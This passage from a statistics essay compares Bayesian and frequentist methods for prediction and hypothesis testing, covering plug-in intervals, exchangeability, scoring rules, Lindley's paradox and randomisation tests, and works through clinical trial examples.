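With the prior that is uniform for the log-odds, averaging over response rates gives the same prediction as the plug-in for one patient, but a very different one for ten. A hospital using the plug-in would put the chance that half or fewer of its next ten patients respond at 3%, while a Bayesian with this prior would put it at 9%. The plug-in calculation uses a response rate of exactly 0.8, but data from ten patients don't rule out rates of 0.6 or 0.7, at which such a result is much more likely.

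The log-odds can be any number, so a uniform prior for them has an infinite total and is not a true probability distribution. Statisticians call such priors improper. Robert and Rousseau explain that they are usable if the posterior has a finite total, which here requires at least one responder and one failure.

The table also shows how much the prior matters when data are scarce. The doctor with sixteen patients' worth of knowledge gives a 35% chance to the result that has a 3% chance under the plug-in method. That knowledge is a great advantage if the earlier drugs resemble this one, but it will mislead the doctor if they don't, and the doctor can't determine which is true from the integral.

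### Five blood-pressure readings

The plug-in's overconfidence is easier to measure with an interval. Suppose a patient's blood pressure on five mornings averages 120, with a standard deviation of 10, and the readings follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the plug-in gives a "95%" interval for the sixth reading of 120 ± 19.6, or about 100 to 140.

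If many patients did this, the sixth reading would fall inside the interval only about 85% of the time. The average of five readings is not exactly the patient's true average, and this alone would lower the coverage to about 93%. The rest of the shortfall comes from estimating the standard deviation from only five readings, since the estimate can easily be too small.

The distribution behind Student's t test supplies the correction. Write s for the standard deviation of the five readings, calculated in the usual way by dividing by four rather than five. The difference between the sixth reading and the average of the first five has a variance 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 times that of a single reading. Divide the difference by s × √1.2, and the result follows Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, whatever the patient's true average and standard deviation. This distribution has 95% of its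 probability between −2.78 and 2.78. The corrected interval is therefore

120 ± 2.78 × √1.2 × 10, or about 90 to 150

It is over half as wide again as the plug-in interval, and it contains the sixth reading 95% of the time.

A Bayesian can get the same interval by using the standard noninformative prior for this problem, which is uniform for the true average and for the logarithm of the standard deviation. Averaging the bell curves over the posterior then gives the predictive distribution for the sixth reading, which is the same t distribution, centred on 120 and scaled by s × √1.2. Its middle 95% again runs from 90 to 150.

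So the improvement over the plug-in comes from allowing for uncertainty about the parameters, which frequentists can also do. According to Tian and colleagues, Fisher derived this interval in 1935 by his own method, without a prior, and the correct frequentist interpretation appeared at about the same time. They report that the plug-in's coverage error usually shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations. With fifty readings, its nominal 95% interval contains the next reading about 94% of the time, so the correction matters mostly for small samples.

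The two schools still interpret the 95% differently, as they do for a confidence interval. Seymour Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, notes that once the readings have been taken, the frequentist can express confidence in the interval but can't assign it a probability. The Bayesian can also use other knowledge, such as how much blood pressure usually varies, to get a narrower interval, but that interval's coverage then depends on whether the knowledge is right for the patient.

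Allowing for uncertainty matters most for rare events. Geisser gives formulas for survival times under the simplest model, in which the risk of death stays constant. If five patients survive for an average of 10 months, the plug-in estimate of the chance that a sixth will survive beyond 30 months is e⁻³, or 5.0%. With a vague prior, Geisser's formula gives (50/80)⁵, or 9.5%. A pension fund, for example, would hold too little money for long survivors if it relied on the plug-in estimate.

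### De Finetti and exchangeability

The argument so far starts with parameters and derives predictions from them, but the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought it should start with predictions. He held that a probability is a degree of belief about something one could observe, such as whether a patient responds, and nobody observes a response rate. As Fortini and Petrone explain, de Finetti treated parameters as an intermediate step between past observations and predictions of future ones.

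De Finetti used the idea of exchangeability to explain why a forecaster who believes only in observations should use a parameter or a prior. Observations are exchangeable for a person if that person's probability for any series of results stays the same when the results are reordered. For example, a doctor who knows nothing that distinguishes the patients will think "responds, fails, responds" as probable as "fails, responds, responds".

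Exchangeable observations can be dependent, and a forecaster needs them to be in order to learn from earlier results. If a doctor treated the patients' responses as independent, with a known probability for each, the first thousand results would not change the prediction for the next patient. Under the uniform prior, the probability that two patients both respond is 1/3, and so is the probability that neither does. The probability that only the first responds is 1/6, the same as the probability that only the second does, so the order makes no difference. But the responses are dependent, because the second patient's chance of responding rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if the first responds.

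De Finetti proved that anyone who considers an unlimited series of yes-or-no observations exchangeable must have probabilities of a particular form. The probability of any given series with r responders among n patients is

∫ θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ π(θ) dθ

for some distribution π. This is exactly what a Bayesian with the prior π would calculate. The theorem also gives θ a meaning in terms of observations, because it is the proportion of responders in the whole unlimited series, and π is the person's distribution for that proportion. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, dates de Finetti's work on exchangeability to 1928–1930 and says that it fills the gap between frequency and probability. The degree of belief and the long-run proportion, which the two schools treat as rival meanings of probability, both appear in this formula.

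Fortini and Petrone illustrate the theorem with balls drawn at random from an urn containing an unknown mixture of two colours. A person who thinks the order of the draws doesn't matter will bet as though someone had first picked the mixture at random. The mixture was in fact fixed all along, so the prior describes the person's information rather than a step in the experiment. This removes one common objection to priors, that a drug's response rate is fixed and not random.

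The theorem requires an unlimited series. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that finite series need a separate version. If an urn holds one white and one black ball and both are drawn, the orders "white, black" and "black, white" are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But the two balls can't be the same colour, and any mixture of independent draws with a fixed chance of white would give two of the same colour some probability.

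*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states the theorem's consequence strongly, saying that for exchangeable data, coherent prediction is equivalent to Bayesian updating. "Coherent" means that the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability together. The theorem is the best theoretical argument for the forecasting half of the common view, since it derives the prior from a judgement about observations instead of assuming one. But it applies equally to every prior, so a doctor whose π is badly wrong will still make bad predictions, even though they are coherent.

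It also depends on exchangeability, which forecasters often have good reason to reject. Fortini and Petrone give conditions that a forecasting rule must satisfy to treat the data as exchangeable. One is that the prediction must not depend on the order of past observations. An economist who gives last year's figures more weight than those from thirty years ago deliberately breaks this condition because the economy has changed. The doctor may also doubt that patients at another hospital are interchangeable with those in the trial. De Finetti and later mathematicians extended the theorem to weaker judgements, such as judging patients exchangeable within each hospital but not between hospitals. Each extension requires the forecaster to say which observations resemble each other, which is usually the difficult part of a forecast.

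### Geisser's predictive programme

Geisser did more than anyone to turn this way of thinking into a programme for practising statisticians. Christensen and Johnson (2007), in *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser*, record how he came to it. In the early 1960s he was working on classification, deciding which of two groups a person belongs to. Fisher's method divided people with a line, but Geisser saw that a Bayesian could give each person a probability of belonging to either group, which made a much finer distinction. He regarded this as a kind of prediction, and in a 1971 paper he argued that statisticians should make prediction their main business. The statistician Jack Good, commenting on the paper, said he had heard that de Finetti had argued for something similar.

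In the 1975 paper, Geisser complains that a client brings a loosely worded question about data, and the statistician turns it into a precise question about a parameter that may not exist. He suggests that this suits statisticians, because nobody can check an estimate of something unobservable. A statistician who makes predictions is at more risk, since a "sly client" can hold back some of the data and test the predictions on them. Geisser makes an exception for quantities such as the speed of light, which are physically real and at least potentially measurable.

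Others have since taken up his position. *Predictive Inference and Scientific Reproducibility* calls the usual focus on parameters "noble, but misguided". *Why Prediction?*, the opening chapter of a textbook, claims that nearly every other aim of statistics, including decision making, is a form of prediction. *Prediction isn’t everything, but everything is prediction* (2024), a blog post, asks whether statistical inference has any aim that can't be described in predictive terms.

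If that were right, a trial would be a forecast about future patients, and the common view's division between experiments and forecasts would have little basis. The claim is true in a rather weak sense, because by de Finetti's theorem "the response rate is above 0.5" is a prediction about a very long series of patients. But restating the hospital's question this way doesn't show whether the hospital should answer it with a posterior probability or with a rule that limits its errors.

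The case for predicting observations does not automatically favour Bayesian methods. Geisser thought it did, and told Christensen and Johnson that frequentist prediction was "a dead end because it didn't give you probabilities". Yet most of his 1975 paper is about a technique that needs no prior. The statistician repeatedly leaves out part of the data and predicts it from the rest. Geisser's sly client could check Bayesian or frequentist predictions.

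### Scoring probability forecasts

A client can't easily check a forecast of 75% for one patient, because the patient either responds or doesn't, and both outcomes are compatible with the forecast. The usual solution is to score each forecast from the stated probability and the outcome, then add up the scores over many forecasts. The scoring rule must be chosen carefully, because a bad one rewards people for misstating their beliefs.

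Suppose the doctor's real probability that the next patient will respond is 0.75. The simplest rule awards the probability that the doctor gave to whatever happened. The logarithmic score awards the natural logarithm of that probability, which is zero for a correct forecast made with certainty and negative otherwise. The expected scores for various stated probabilities are:

| Stated probability | Expected score, simplest rule | Expected logarithmic score |
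|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.550 | −0.612 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | −0.562 |
| 0.80 | 0.650 | −0.570 |
| 0.90 | 0.700 | −0.655 |
| 1.00 | 0.750 | minus infinity |

Under the simplest rule, the doctor does best by claiming to be certain, but under the logarithmic score, the doctor does best by stating 0.75. More generally, if the real probability is p and the stated one is q, the expected logarithmic score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the score is highest when q equals p.

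A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The Brier score, another common choice, is also proper. It penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a response as 1 and a failure as 0. If the real probability is 0.75, the expected penalty is 0.1875 for stating 0.75 and 0.19 for stating 0.8. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0 and then sees it happen receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score but a penalty of only 1 under the Brier score.

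A proper scoring rule encourages people to report their actual beliefs, but it doesn't make those beliefs accurate. If one doctor puts the next patient's chance at 0.76 and another puts it at 0.63, each expects their own figure to score best. Comparing their scores over many patients will show which doctor knew more. Checking whether a Bayesian's stated probabilities match observed frequencies is a separate task that requires real forecasts.

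### Aitchison's comparison

In 1975 the statistician John Aitchison used the logarithmic score to compare predictive distributions with plug-ins. A forecaster's loss is the amount by which their expected score falls short of that of someone who knows the true distribution of the next observation. This loss, called the Kullback–Leibler loss, is the average of log(p(y | θ)/p̂(y)), where p̂ is the forecast and y is drawn from the true distribution. Because a forecast depends on the data the forecaster saw, Aitchison also averaged the loss over all the data sets that might have occurred.

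George, Liang and Xu (2006), in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback-Leibler loss*, describe how, for any prior, the predictive distribution has the smallest possible average loss, where the average weights the possible parameter values by that prior. A frequentist may not find this very impressive, because it means that a forecaster with the right prior can't do better than use it.

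The second result should impress a frequentist more, because it doesn't depend on believing the prior. For normally distributed data with a known standard deviation, the predictive distribution from a uniform prior has a smaller expected loss than the plug-in distribution, whatever the true mean is. With n observations, the expected loss is ½ log(1 + 1/n) for the predictive distribution and 1/(2n) for the plug-in, which is always larger. George and Xu (2010), in *Bayesian Predictive Density Estimation*, report that Aitchison found the same for gamma distributions, a family that includes Geisser's model of survival times.

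The size of the Bayesian advantage depends on which parameters are unknown. With five observations and a known standard deviation, the expected losses are 0.100 for the plug-in prediction and 0.091 for the Bayesian one, a negligible difference. For the five blood-pressure readings, whose standard deviation is also unknown, the losses are 0.56 and 0.22. In that second case, the plug-in prediction typically assigns the actual outcome about 57% of the probability density that a forecaster who knew the true mean and standard deviation would, and the Bayesian prediction about 80%.

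Aitchison's result against plug-in prediction assumes that the model is correct and depends on the choice of loss, so *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference in High-dimensional Regression* (2023) is too strong as a general verdict when it calls the practice a "malpractice" that he denounced. The Kullback–Leibler loss averages over outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities, so it heavily penalises a forecaster who thinks something nearly impossible when it isn't. Reversing the roles of the true and forecast probabilities gives a loss that averages in proportion to the forecast ones. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) shows that, for bell-curve data with known spread, the best Bayesian forecast under this reversed loss is a plug-in that uses a Bayesian estimate. The original loss is the natural choice when forecasts will be scored against what happens.

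The uniform prior also stops being the best choice when there are three or more averages to predict at once. George and colleagues explain that another prior then does better, whatever the true averages are. It favours values near a chosen point, and so pulls the predictions towards that point. The improvement is greatest when the true averages are near that point, but there is no loss on average when they are far away. Charles Stein had already shown that the obvious method of estimation, which estimates each average separately, can be improved in the same way.

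A forecasting method is admissible if no other method does at least as well for every true average and better for some. For bell-curve data with known spread, *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) proves that every admissible method under the Kullback–Leibler loss is Bayesian, possibly with an improper prior. George and Xu add that for any other method, including any plug-in, some Bayesian forecast does at least as well whatever the true averages are. A frequentist who accepts the model and the loss therefore has no reason to look outside the Bayesian methods, but still has to choose a prior.

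## How prior odds and costs connect the two methods

The Neyman–Pearson method leaves the choice of α to the hospital. A Bayesian calculates the cutoff from the prior and the costs of the two errors, and in the ten-patient trial the result is always a Neyman–Pearson test.

A hospital that adopts a useless drug wastes money, and one that declines a good drug forgoes a benefit. Its expected cost is

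(prior of the null × cost of a Type I error × α) + (prior of the alternative × cost of a Type II error × β)

To minimise this, the hospital can consider each possible result separately. Adopting the drug after a given result adds the prior of the null, times the result's probability under the null, times the cost of a Type I error. Declining it adds the same product for the alternative and a Type II error. Adopting is cheaper when

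likelihood ratio > (prior odds for the null) × (cost of a Type I error ÷ cost of a Type II error)

where the prior odds are the prior of the null divided by the prior of the alternative. Rejecting the null when the likelihood ratio passes a cutoff is exactly what the Neyman–Pearson lemma recommends. Fowlie (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors*, gives a short reason why the two must agree. If another rule had the same α and more power, it would also have a lower expected cost, so the first rule could not have been the cheapest.

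### What a cutoff implies

The likelihood ratio in the ten-patient trial is 1.72 at seven responders and 6.87 at eight, so the rule "eight or more" has the lowest expected loss when the right-hand side of the formula lies between those two numbers. The table gives this range for each rule, first for someone who thinks the two response rates equally probable and then for someone who has seen nine in ten such drugs fail.

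| Adopt if the number of responders is | Cheapest if a false adoption costs this many times a missed benefit (even prior odds) | The same, with prior odds of nine to one against the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 0.43 to 1.72 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| 8 or more | 1.72 to 6.87 | 0.19 to 0.76 |
| 9 or more | 6.87 to 27.5 | 0.76 to 3.1 |
| 10 | 27.5 to 110 | 3.1 to 12 |

A hospital that uses "eight or more" will adopt the drug after eight responses regardless of the prior odds. If those odds were nine to one against the drug, the null hypothesis still has a probability of about 0.57 at that point, so the hospital rejects a hypothesis that is probably true. This is sensible if missing a good drug costs twice as much as adopting a useless one, because adopting then has an expected cost of 0.57 and declining has one of 0.87. But if the two errors cost the same, a hospital with this prior should require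 at least nine responses. It would then make a wrong decision in 7.2% of such trials, compared with 8.1% under "eight or more".

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) has a more extreme case. A signal is present one time in a million, a false alarm costs 100, and detecting a real signal earns 1,000,000. The formula gives a cutoff of 100. Just above that cutoff, the probability of a signal is only about one in ten thousand, but raising the alarm still has the higher expected payoff.

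Someone who sees the hospital use "eight or more" can work backwards to the product of its prior odds and its cost ratio, but not to either one separately. For example, someone who is optimistic about a drug but very worried about adopting a useless one may use the same test as someone who is pessimistic about the drug but hardly minds that mistake.

### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald extended this connection beyond two hypotheses. In his 1950 book, he treated both tests and estimates as decision rules and compared them by their expected loss at each possible value of the parameter. His complete class theorem connects Bayesian rules with admissible ones. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well at every parameter value and better at one or more.

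Duanmu and Roy (2016) state in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that if the parameter has finitely many possible values and losses are finite, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior. Conversely, a rule is admissible if it minimises expected loss for a prior that gives every value nonzero probability.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains this geometrically. For the ten patients, we can plot each rule, including rules that randomize, as a point with α on one axis and β on the other. The points fill a convex region, and the admissible rules lie along its lower edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The line's slope gives the relative weight on the two errors for which the rule at that point has the smallest weighted sum of α and β.

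The connection weakens when the parameter can take infinitely many values. Duanmu and Roy prove that it nearly holds if the range is compact (such as a response rate between 0 and 1) and the expected losses vary continuously. In that case, a rule is Bayesian exactly when no other rule improves on it by some fixed amount at every parameter value. If the parameter can be any number, an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayesian rules, or may need an improper prior. Stein showed that such limits can be inadmissible when estimating three or more averages.

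Savage wrote in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) that careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities. Steinhardt replies in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* that the theorem doesn't help anyone choose a rule. It guarantees that some Bayesian rule is at least as good as the one in use, but doesn't identify which one, and many other Bayesian rules are terrible.

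The ten-patient example shows this. "Never adopt the drug" is admissible, because any rule with more power has a higher α. It is also Bayesian for someone whose prior odds multiplied by cost ratio exceed 110. A hospital that ignores half its data and adopts the drug if at least four of the first five patients respond is using an inadmissible rule, because requiring seven or more responses among all ten patients gives both a lower α and more power. Yet if half of all drugs work, the five-patient rule errs in about 22% of trials, while "never adopt" errs in 50%.

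In the comments on Steinhardt's essay, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky answers that Bayesianism is a background theory that should explain why a good method works, rather than a set of methods. That may be right, but it implies that a hospital needs more than Bayes' theorem to choose a cutoff.

The minimax criterion can be used to choose a rule without a prior. It picks the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, use it to interpret the common choice of 5% for α and 80% for power. With 80% power, the Type II error rate is 20%, so the two expected losses are equal if a Type I error is four times as bad as a Type II error (4 × 0.05 = 0.20).

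Armstrong and colleagues also recount Savage's argument that a group with differing priors might accept a minimax rule in advance, if its worst expected loss was small enough that nobody thought the rule a serious mistake. The members have to bind themselves to the rule. If the two errors are equally bad, someone who began at nine to one against the drug will want to back out after eight responses. Publishing an analysis plan before the trial makes backing out harder.

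### The same α at every sample size

Even someone who never states a prior can be inconsistent in trading one type of error against the other. The Bayesian statisticians Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage argued that anyone who makes this trade consistently will behave like a Bayesian. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, criticises their argument and sets it out formally in an appendix.

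Neyman and Pearson's theory doesn't determine whether an α of 0.01 with a β of 0.05 is better than 0.02 for both. Suppose a hospital finds two tests equally good, one with an α of 0.1 and a β of 0, the other with an α of 0 and a β of 0.1. It should then be willing to choose between them by tossing a coin. The coin toss produces an α and a β of 0.05 each, so the hospital should also regard a test with those error rates as equally good. Lindley and Savage assume more generally that two equally good tests remain equally good when the hospital mixes each with the same third test in the same proportions. It follows that the hospital must trade α against β at one fixed rate, whatever tests are available. This is the same as minimising a weighted sum of α and β, as a Bayesian does.

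A hospital that uses the same α at every sample size breaks this requirement. In the blood-pressure trial, where α is 0.025 and the alternative is an effect of half a standard deviation, the likelihood ratio at the cutoff is the rate at which the hospital trades one type of error for the other.

| Patients in each arm | Power | Likelihood ratio at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 6.4 |
| 85 | 0.90 | 2.9 |
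| 337 | more than 0.9999 | 1/4,200 |

With 337 patients in each arm, a result at the cutoff is 4,200 times more probable if the drug does nothing than if it works, but the hospital still rejects "no difference". This would be justified only if the hospital's prior odds or costs changed enormously with the size of the trial.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing*, describe the inconsistency in terms of gambling. Someone whose preferences conflict in this way will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, and Schervish and his colleagues measure how fast the money is lost. Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk*, doubts that this will persuade experimenters, who don't bet. The theorem also multiplies expected losses by numbers that correspond to nothing in a laboratory.

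Malinsky instead shows, without using bets or priors, that the hospital can reduce both kinds of error on average by being stricter where it has more data. Suppose it runs one trial with 85 patients in each arm and another with 337, both at an α of 0.025. Its average β over the two is 4.8%. If it uses an α of 0.045 in the small trial and 0.001 in the large one, its average α falls to 2.3% and its average β to 3.0%.

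This is a serious objection to a universal 5% rule, and Malinsky applies it to particle physics, where journals require an α of about 3 in 10 million for a discovery, however much data an experiment has collected. It is less serious for a well-planned trial, because the likelihood ratio at the cutoff depends only on α and power, and investigators choose the sample size to achieve a set power. Those who recruit 337 patients per arm are normally looking for an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation, for which their power is 90% and the ratio is again about 3. Setting the power this way keeps the trade-off constant, although it may still be the wrong trade-off for the drug's prospects and costs.

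Birnbaum objects to the coin toss. He distinguishes deciding to do something, such as putting a batch of lamps on the market, from deciding that a hypothesis has strong support. He accepts Lindley and Savage's assumption for the lamp manufacturer, but a geneticist who wants to know which chromosome carries a gene might reasonably reject it. With an α and a β of 0.05, either verdict is supported by a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1. With an α of 0.1 and a β of 0, one verdict is conclusive but the other is supported by a ratio of only 10 to 1. A geneticist who wants strong evidence whichever verdict is reached may find this second test and its reverse, with an α of 0 and a β of 0.1, equally good, but prefer the first test to both. Tossing a coin to choose between those two gives the same average error rates as the first test, but doesn't guarantee strong evidence.

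The objection holds for the geneticist but not for the hospital, which has to adopt or decline the drug. It also doesn't justify a fixed α in research, because a likelihood ratio of 4,200 to 1 in favor of the null is poor evidence against the null. In *Decisions as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's Confidence Concept*, John Pratt (1977) doubted that Birnbaum could keep error rates as a measure of evidence without becoming a Bayesian. He described himself as "filled more with admiration than with confidence" by such attempts, which don't settle which test statistic to use or which repetitions to consider.

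### Bayes factors

A composite alternative such as "the rate is above 0.5" gives the data a definite probability only after someone averages over a prior for the rate. The Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio after this averaging:

Bayes factor = (probability of the data averaged over the prior under the alternative) ÷ (the same average under the null)

Because the null here is simple, the probability of the data under it needs no averaging over parameter values. Multiplying the prior odds for the alternative by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. Some researchers also use Bayes factors to decide when to stop an experiment.

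Suppose there are eight responders out of ten, and the alternative makes all rates between 0.5 and 1 equally probable. The Bayes factor is then 4.0, compared with a likelihood ratio of 6.9 for a rate of exactly 0.8. The Bayes factor is lower because it averages over rates such as 0.55 and 0.99, which fit the data less well.

Fowlie points out that averaging a composite hypothesis over the prior turns it into a simple one, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies. Among all tests with a given α, the one that rejects when the Bayes factor is large has the highest average power over the prior. A frequentist who doesn't believe the prior can still use this result by treating the prior as a description of where the test most needs power.

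Prior weights help with a problem that Neyman and Pearson could not fully solve, testing for benefit and harm at once. Suppose the hospital puts 90% of the prior weight on response rates above 0.5 and 10% on rates below, spread evenly on each side. Requiring a Bayes factor of at least 3 then means rejecting the null hypothesis when eight or more patients respond, or when none do. This test has an α of 57/1024, or 0.056, and no other test with that α has more average power under those weights. The α is an ordinary frequentist error rate, even though the prior helped determine which results lead to rejection.

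### Lindley's paradox

The prior affects the size of a Bayes factor much more than it affects the choice of a one-sided test. As a result, a test can reject a null hypothesis that the Bayes factor favors. Harold Jeffreys noticed this in 1939, and Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957.

Suppose 10,000 patients take a drug and their blood pressure falls by an average of 0.196 points. Individual changes have a standard deviation of 10, so the standard error is 0.1 and the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero. Statisticians write this as z = 1.96. A two-sided test at 5% rejects "no effect". The Bayesian needs a prior for the effect under the alternative, and suppose it is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) gives a formula for this case that simplifies to

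odds from the data in favour of the null = √(n + 1) × exp(−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1))

With n = 10,000 and z = 1.96, this is 100 × 0.147, or about 15 to 1 for the null. Someone who began with even odds would give "no effect" a probability of 0.94, even though the test rejects it on the same data. With a million patients and the same z, the odds would be 147 to 1.

The 0.147 favours the alternative, because the best-fitting effect makes the data 6.8 times as probable as no effect does. The 100 penalises the alternative for spreading its probability over effects of 10 or 20 points in either direction, when the data rule out nearly all of them. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls this penalty the "Ockham factor" and warns that it can be large and arbitrary.

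The usual reply is that the paradox depends on the prior under the alternative. Few doctors would expect a blood-pressure drug to have such a wide range of effects. The data favour the null by only 1.5 to 1 if the prior's standard deviation is 1 point, and they favour the alternative by 2.1 to 1 if it is 0.2 points. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors intended to be unaffected by the sample size, and under these the paradox disappears.

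This reply restores consistency, but the Bayesian must now defend a particular prior. It also doesn't fully vindicate the test, because a result that only just reaches 5% is weak evidence against the null even on the most favourable assumptions. The evidence is at most 2.1 to 1 under any bell-curve prior centred on zero, and at most 6.8 to 1 under any alternative at all.

Vague priors also behave differently in testing and in forecasting. A uniform prior for the true average gave a good interval for the patient's sixth blood-pressure reading. In a test of an exact value, widening the prior under the alternative increases the Bayes factor in favour of the null without limit, whatever the data. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, therefore reads the paradox partly as a warning against improper priors in testing. He also cites Sprenger's example about extrasensory perception,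 in which the p-value is 0.003 but the Bayes factor is 12 in favour of the null.

*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* objects that if the null is false, z can't stay at 1.96 as the sample grows, because it tends to increase with the square root of n. This is true, but an investigator with one finished study of 10,000 patients still has to interpret its result.

For that, it is more useful to remember that a larger study detects smaller effects at a fixed p-value, as Mayo recommends in her post *P-values overstate the evidence against the null* (2014). The 95% confidence interval here runs from almost 0 to 0.39 points, so the drug has little medical value whether or not its effect is exactly zero. The post also mentions the statistician Jack Good's proposal to require a smaller p-value as the sample grows. Robert's *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) reports the same conclusion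 from Jeffreys's theory. With the wide prior above, data from 100 patients begin to favour the alternative at a z of about 2.2, but data from 10,000 do so only at about 3.0.

### When the best decision ignores significance

So far, we have assumed that the cost of an error is fixed. In practice, the cost usually depends on how good or bad the drug is, so the best decision may not depend at all on whether the result is statistically significant.

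Gelman, in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, imagines a company considering an innovation that costs $10,000. Its prior for the benefit is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $100,000. An experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the benefit with standard error s. The company can afford to lose the money, so it should adopt the innovation if the average of its posterior exceeds the cost. That average is the estimate divided by 1 + (s/100,000)², which gives the rule

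adopt if estimate > 10,000 × (1 + (s/100,000)²)

With a standard error of $100,000, the company should adopt the innovation if the estimate exceeds $20,000. An estimate of $25,000 is a quarter of a standard error above zero, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.40, so it isn't significant at any conventional level. But the expected benefit is $12,500, so adopting gains $2,500 on average. The company would lose money nearly half the time, but the possible gains are large enough to outweigh the losses.

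A significant result can also mislead. If the estimate is $9,000 and the standard error is $4,000, the estimate is 2.25 standard errors above zero, but the company should decline the innovation because it costs more than it is worth. No single significance threshold leads to the right decision in both cases.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens had said he could convert any yes-or-no decision of this kind into a p-value threshold. Gelman replied that the threshold would change with the cost, the prior and the standard error, and so could not be set before seeing the data. That conclusion is too strong for a designed experiment, because investigators who know the sample size and roughly how much the measurements vary also know the standard error in advance. With a standard error of $100,000, Gelman's rule is a Neyman–Pearson test of "no benefit" with an α of 0.42. Lakens is right that the rule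 can be written as a p-value threshold, but the threshold does not come from the usual 5% convention.

Few people who use the 5% level have a figure in mind for how much worse a false adoption must be than a missed benefit to justify it. The figure can be calculated, but it depends on how losses are measured. If losses depend only on whether the benefit is positive, and the prior is flat, a one-sided 5% test is best when a false adoption is 19 times as bad as a missed benefit. Gelman thinks such losses are strange, because they make a gain of a billion dollars no better than one of 50 cents. Armstrong and colleagues consider losses that grow with the size of the effect, and use the minimax regret criterion, which minimizes the worst-case shortfall from the best decision. Without extra weight on harm, this leads to adopting whichever treatment did better in the trial, an α of 0.5. A 5% level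 requires treating a given amount of harm as 102.4 times as bad as missing the same amount of benefit.

Gelman nonetheless gives reasons someone might keep a significance threshold. Results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same standard method, and a Bayesian decision analysis has "lots of knobs" that a researcher can turn by mistake or to cheat. A company deciding how to spend its own money gains nothing by cheating itself, but a drug manufacturer that chose the prior and costs for its own trial would have a strong incentive to choose favourable ones.

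## The case for controlled error rates in designed experiments

Gelman's company can use whatever prior it likes because it risks only its own money, but the results of a drug trial also have to convince people who did not run it. Defenders of Neyman–Pearson tests in designed experiments argue that random assignment guarantees the Type I error rate, so nobody has to assume it. They add that this guarantee holds whatever anyone believed beforehand, and that people who use the same procedure many times have good reason to care how often it errs.

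### A guarantee from drawing lots

Suppose eight patients volunteer for a small blood-pressure trial. The investigators draw lots to choose four for the drug, and the others get a placebo. Blood pressure then falls by these amounts:

- drug: 14, 11, 9 and 6 points
- placebo: 7, 5, 3 and 0 points

The null hypothesis is that the drug makes no difference to any patient. If so, the patient whose pressure fell by 14 points would have had the same fall on the placebo, and the other seven patients' results would also have been the same on either treatment. The random draw would then have decided only which four of the eight numbers were labeled "drug".

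There are 70 ways to choose four patients out of eight, and the draw makes them all equally probable. The falls in the drug group add up to 40. Only one choice gives a higher total, 41, by replacing the 6 with the 7. Two choices in 70 therefore give a total of 40 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The next highest totals are 39 and 38. If the investigators decide beforehand to reject the null hypothesis when the actual choice has one of the three highest totals, α is 3/70, or 0.043.

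This is a randomisation test, an idea usually credited to Fisher. The falls don't have to follow a bell curve, and the patients don't have to resemble each other or represent anyone else. With any other eight numbers, the rule would still reject a true null hypothesis for three of the 70 choices, or fewer if some totals tie. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, prove more generally that the limit on Type I errors holds without any assumption about the sample, provided the investigators know the probability of each assignment and the null hypothesis specifies what would have happened under the other assignments.

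The investigators can also compare the groups with any test statistic they can compute from the data, as *Adaptive sample splitting for randomization tests* (2025) notes. They could use a Bayesian model to calculate it. A bad model would reduce the test's power but would not raise α.

Zhang and Zhao show what can happen without this protection. Six wards of a Melbourne hospital stopped their weekend allied health services, one ward a month in random order, to test whether patients would then stay longer. A standard linear model that compares patients admitted before and after the change gives a p-value that rounds to 0.0000. Comparing the same difference with those that the 720 possible orders would have produced gives a p-value of 0.083. Stays were getting longer throughout the trial, and the linear model counts some of that trend as an effect of the change.

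After adjusting for ward and month, the randomisation test gives a p-value of 0.007 and the model gives 0.0001, so both now reject at the 5% level. But the model's 90% confidence interval without adjustment does not overlap its interval after adjusting for ward. The corresponding randomisation intervals are wider and do overlap.

The guarantee covers only the hypothesis that the drug affects nobody. If a drug helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, its average effect is zero but that hypothesis is false, so the test may reject it more than 3/70 of the time. A hospital that takes rejection to mean "helps on average" could therefore be wrong more often than α suggests.

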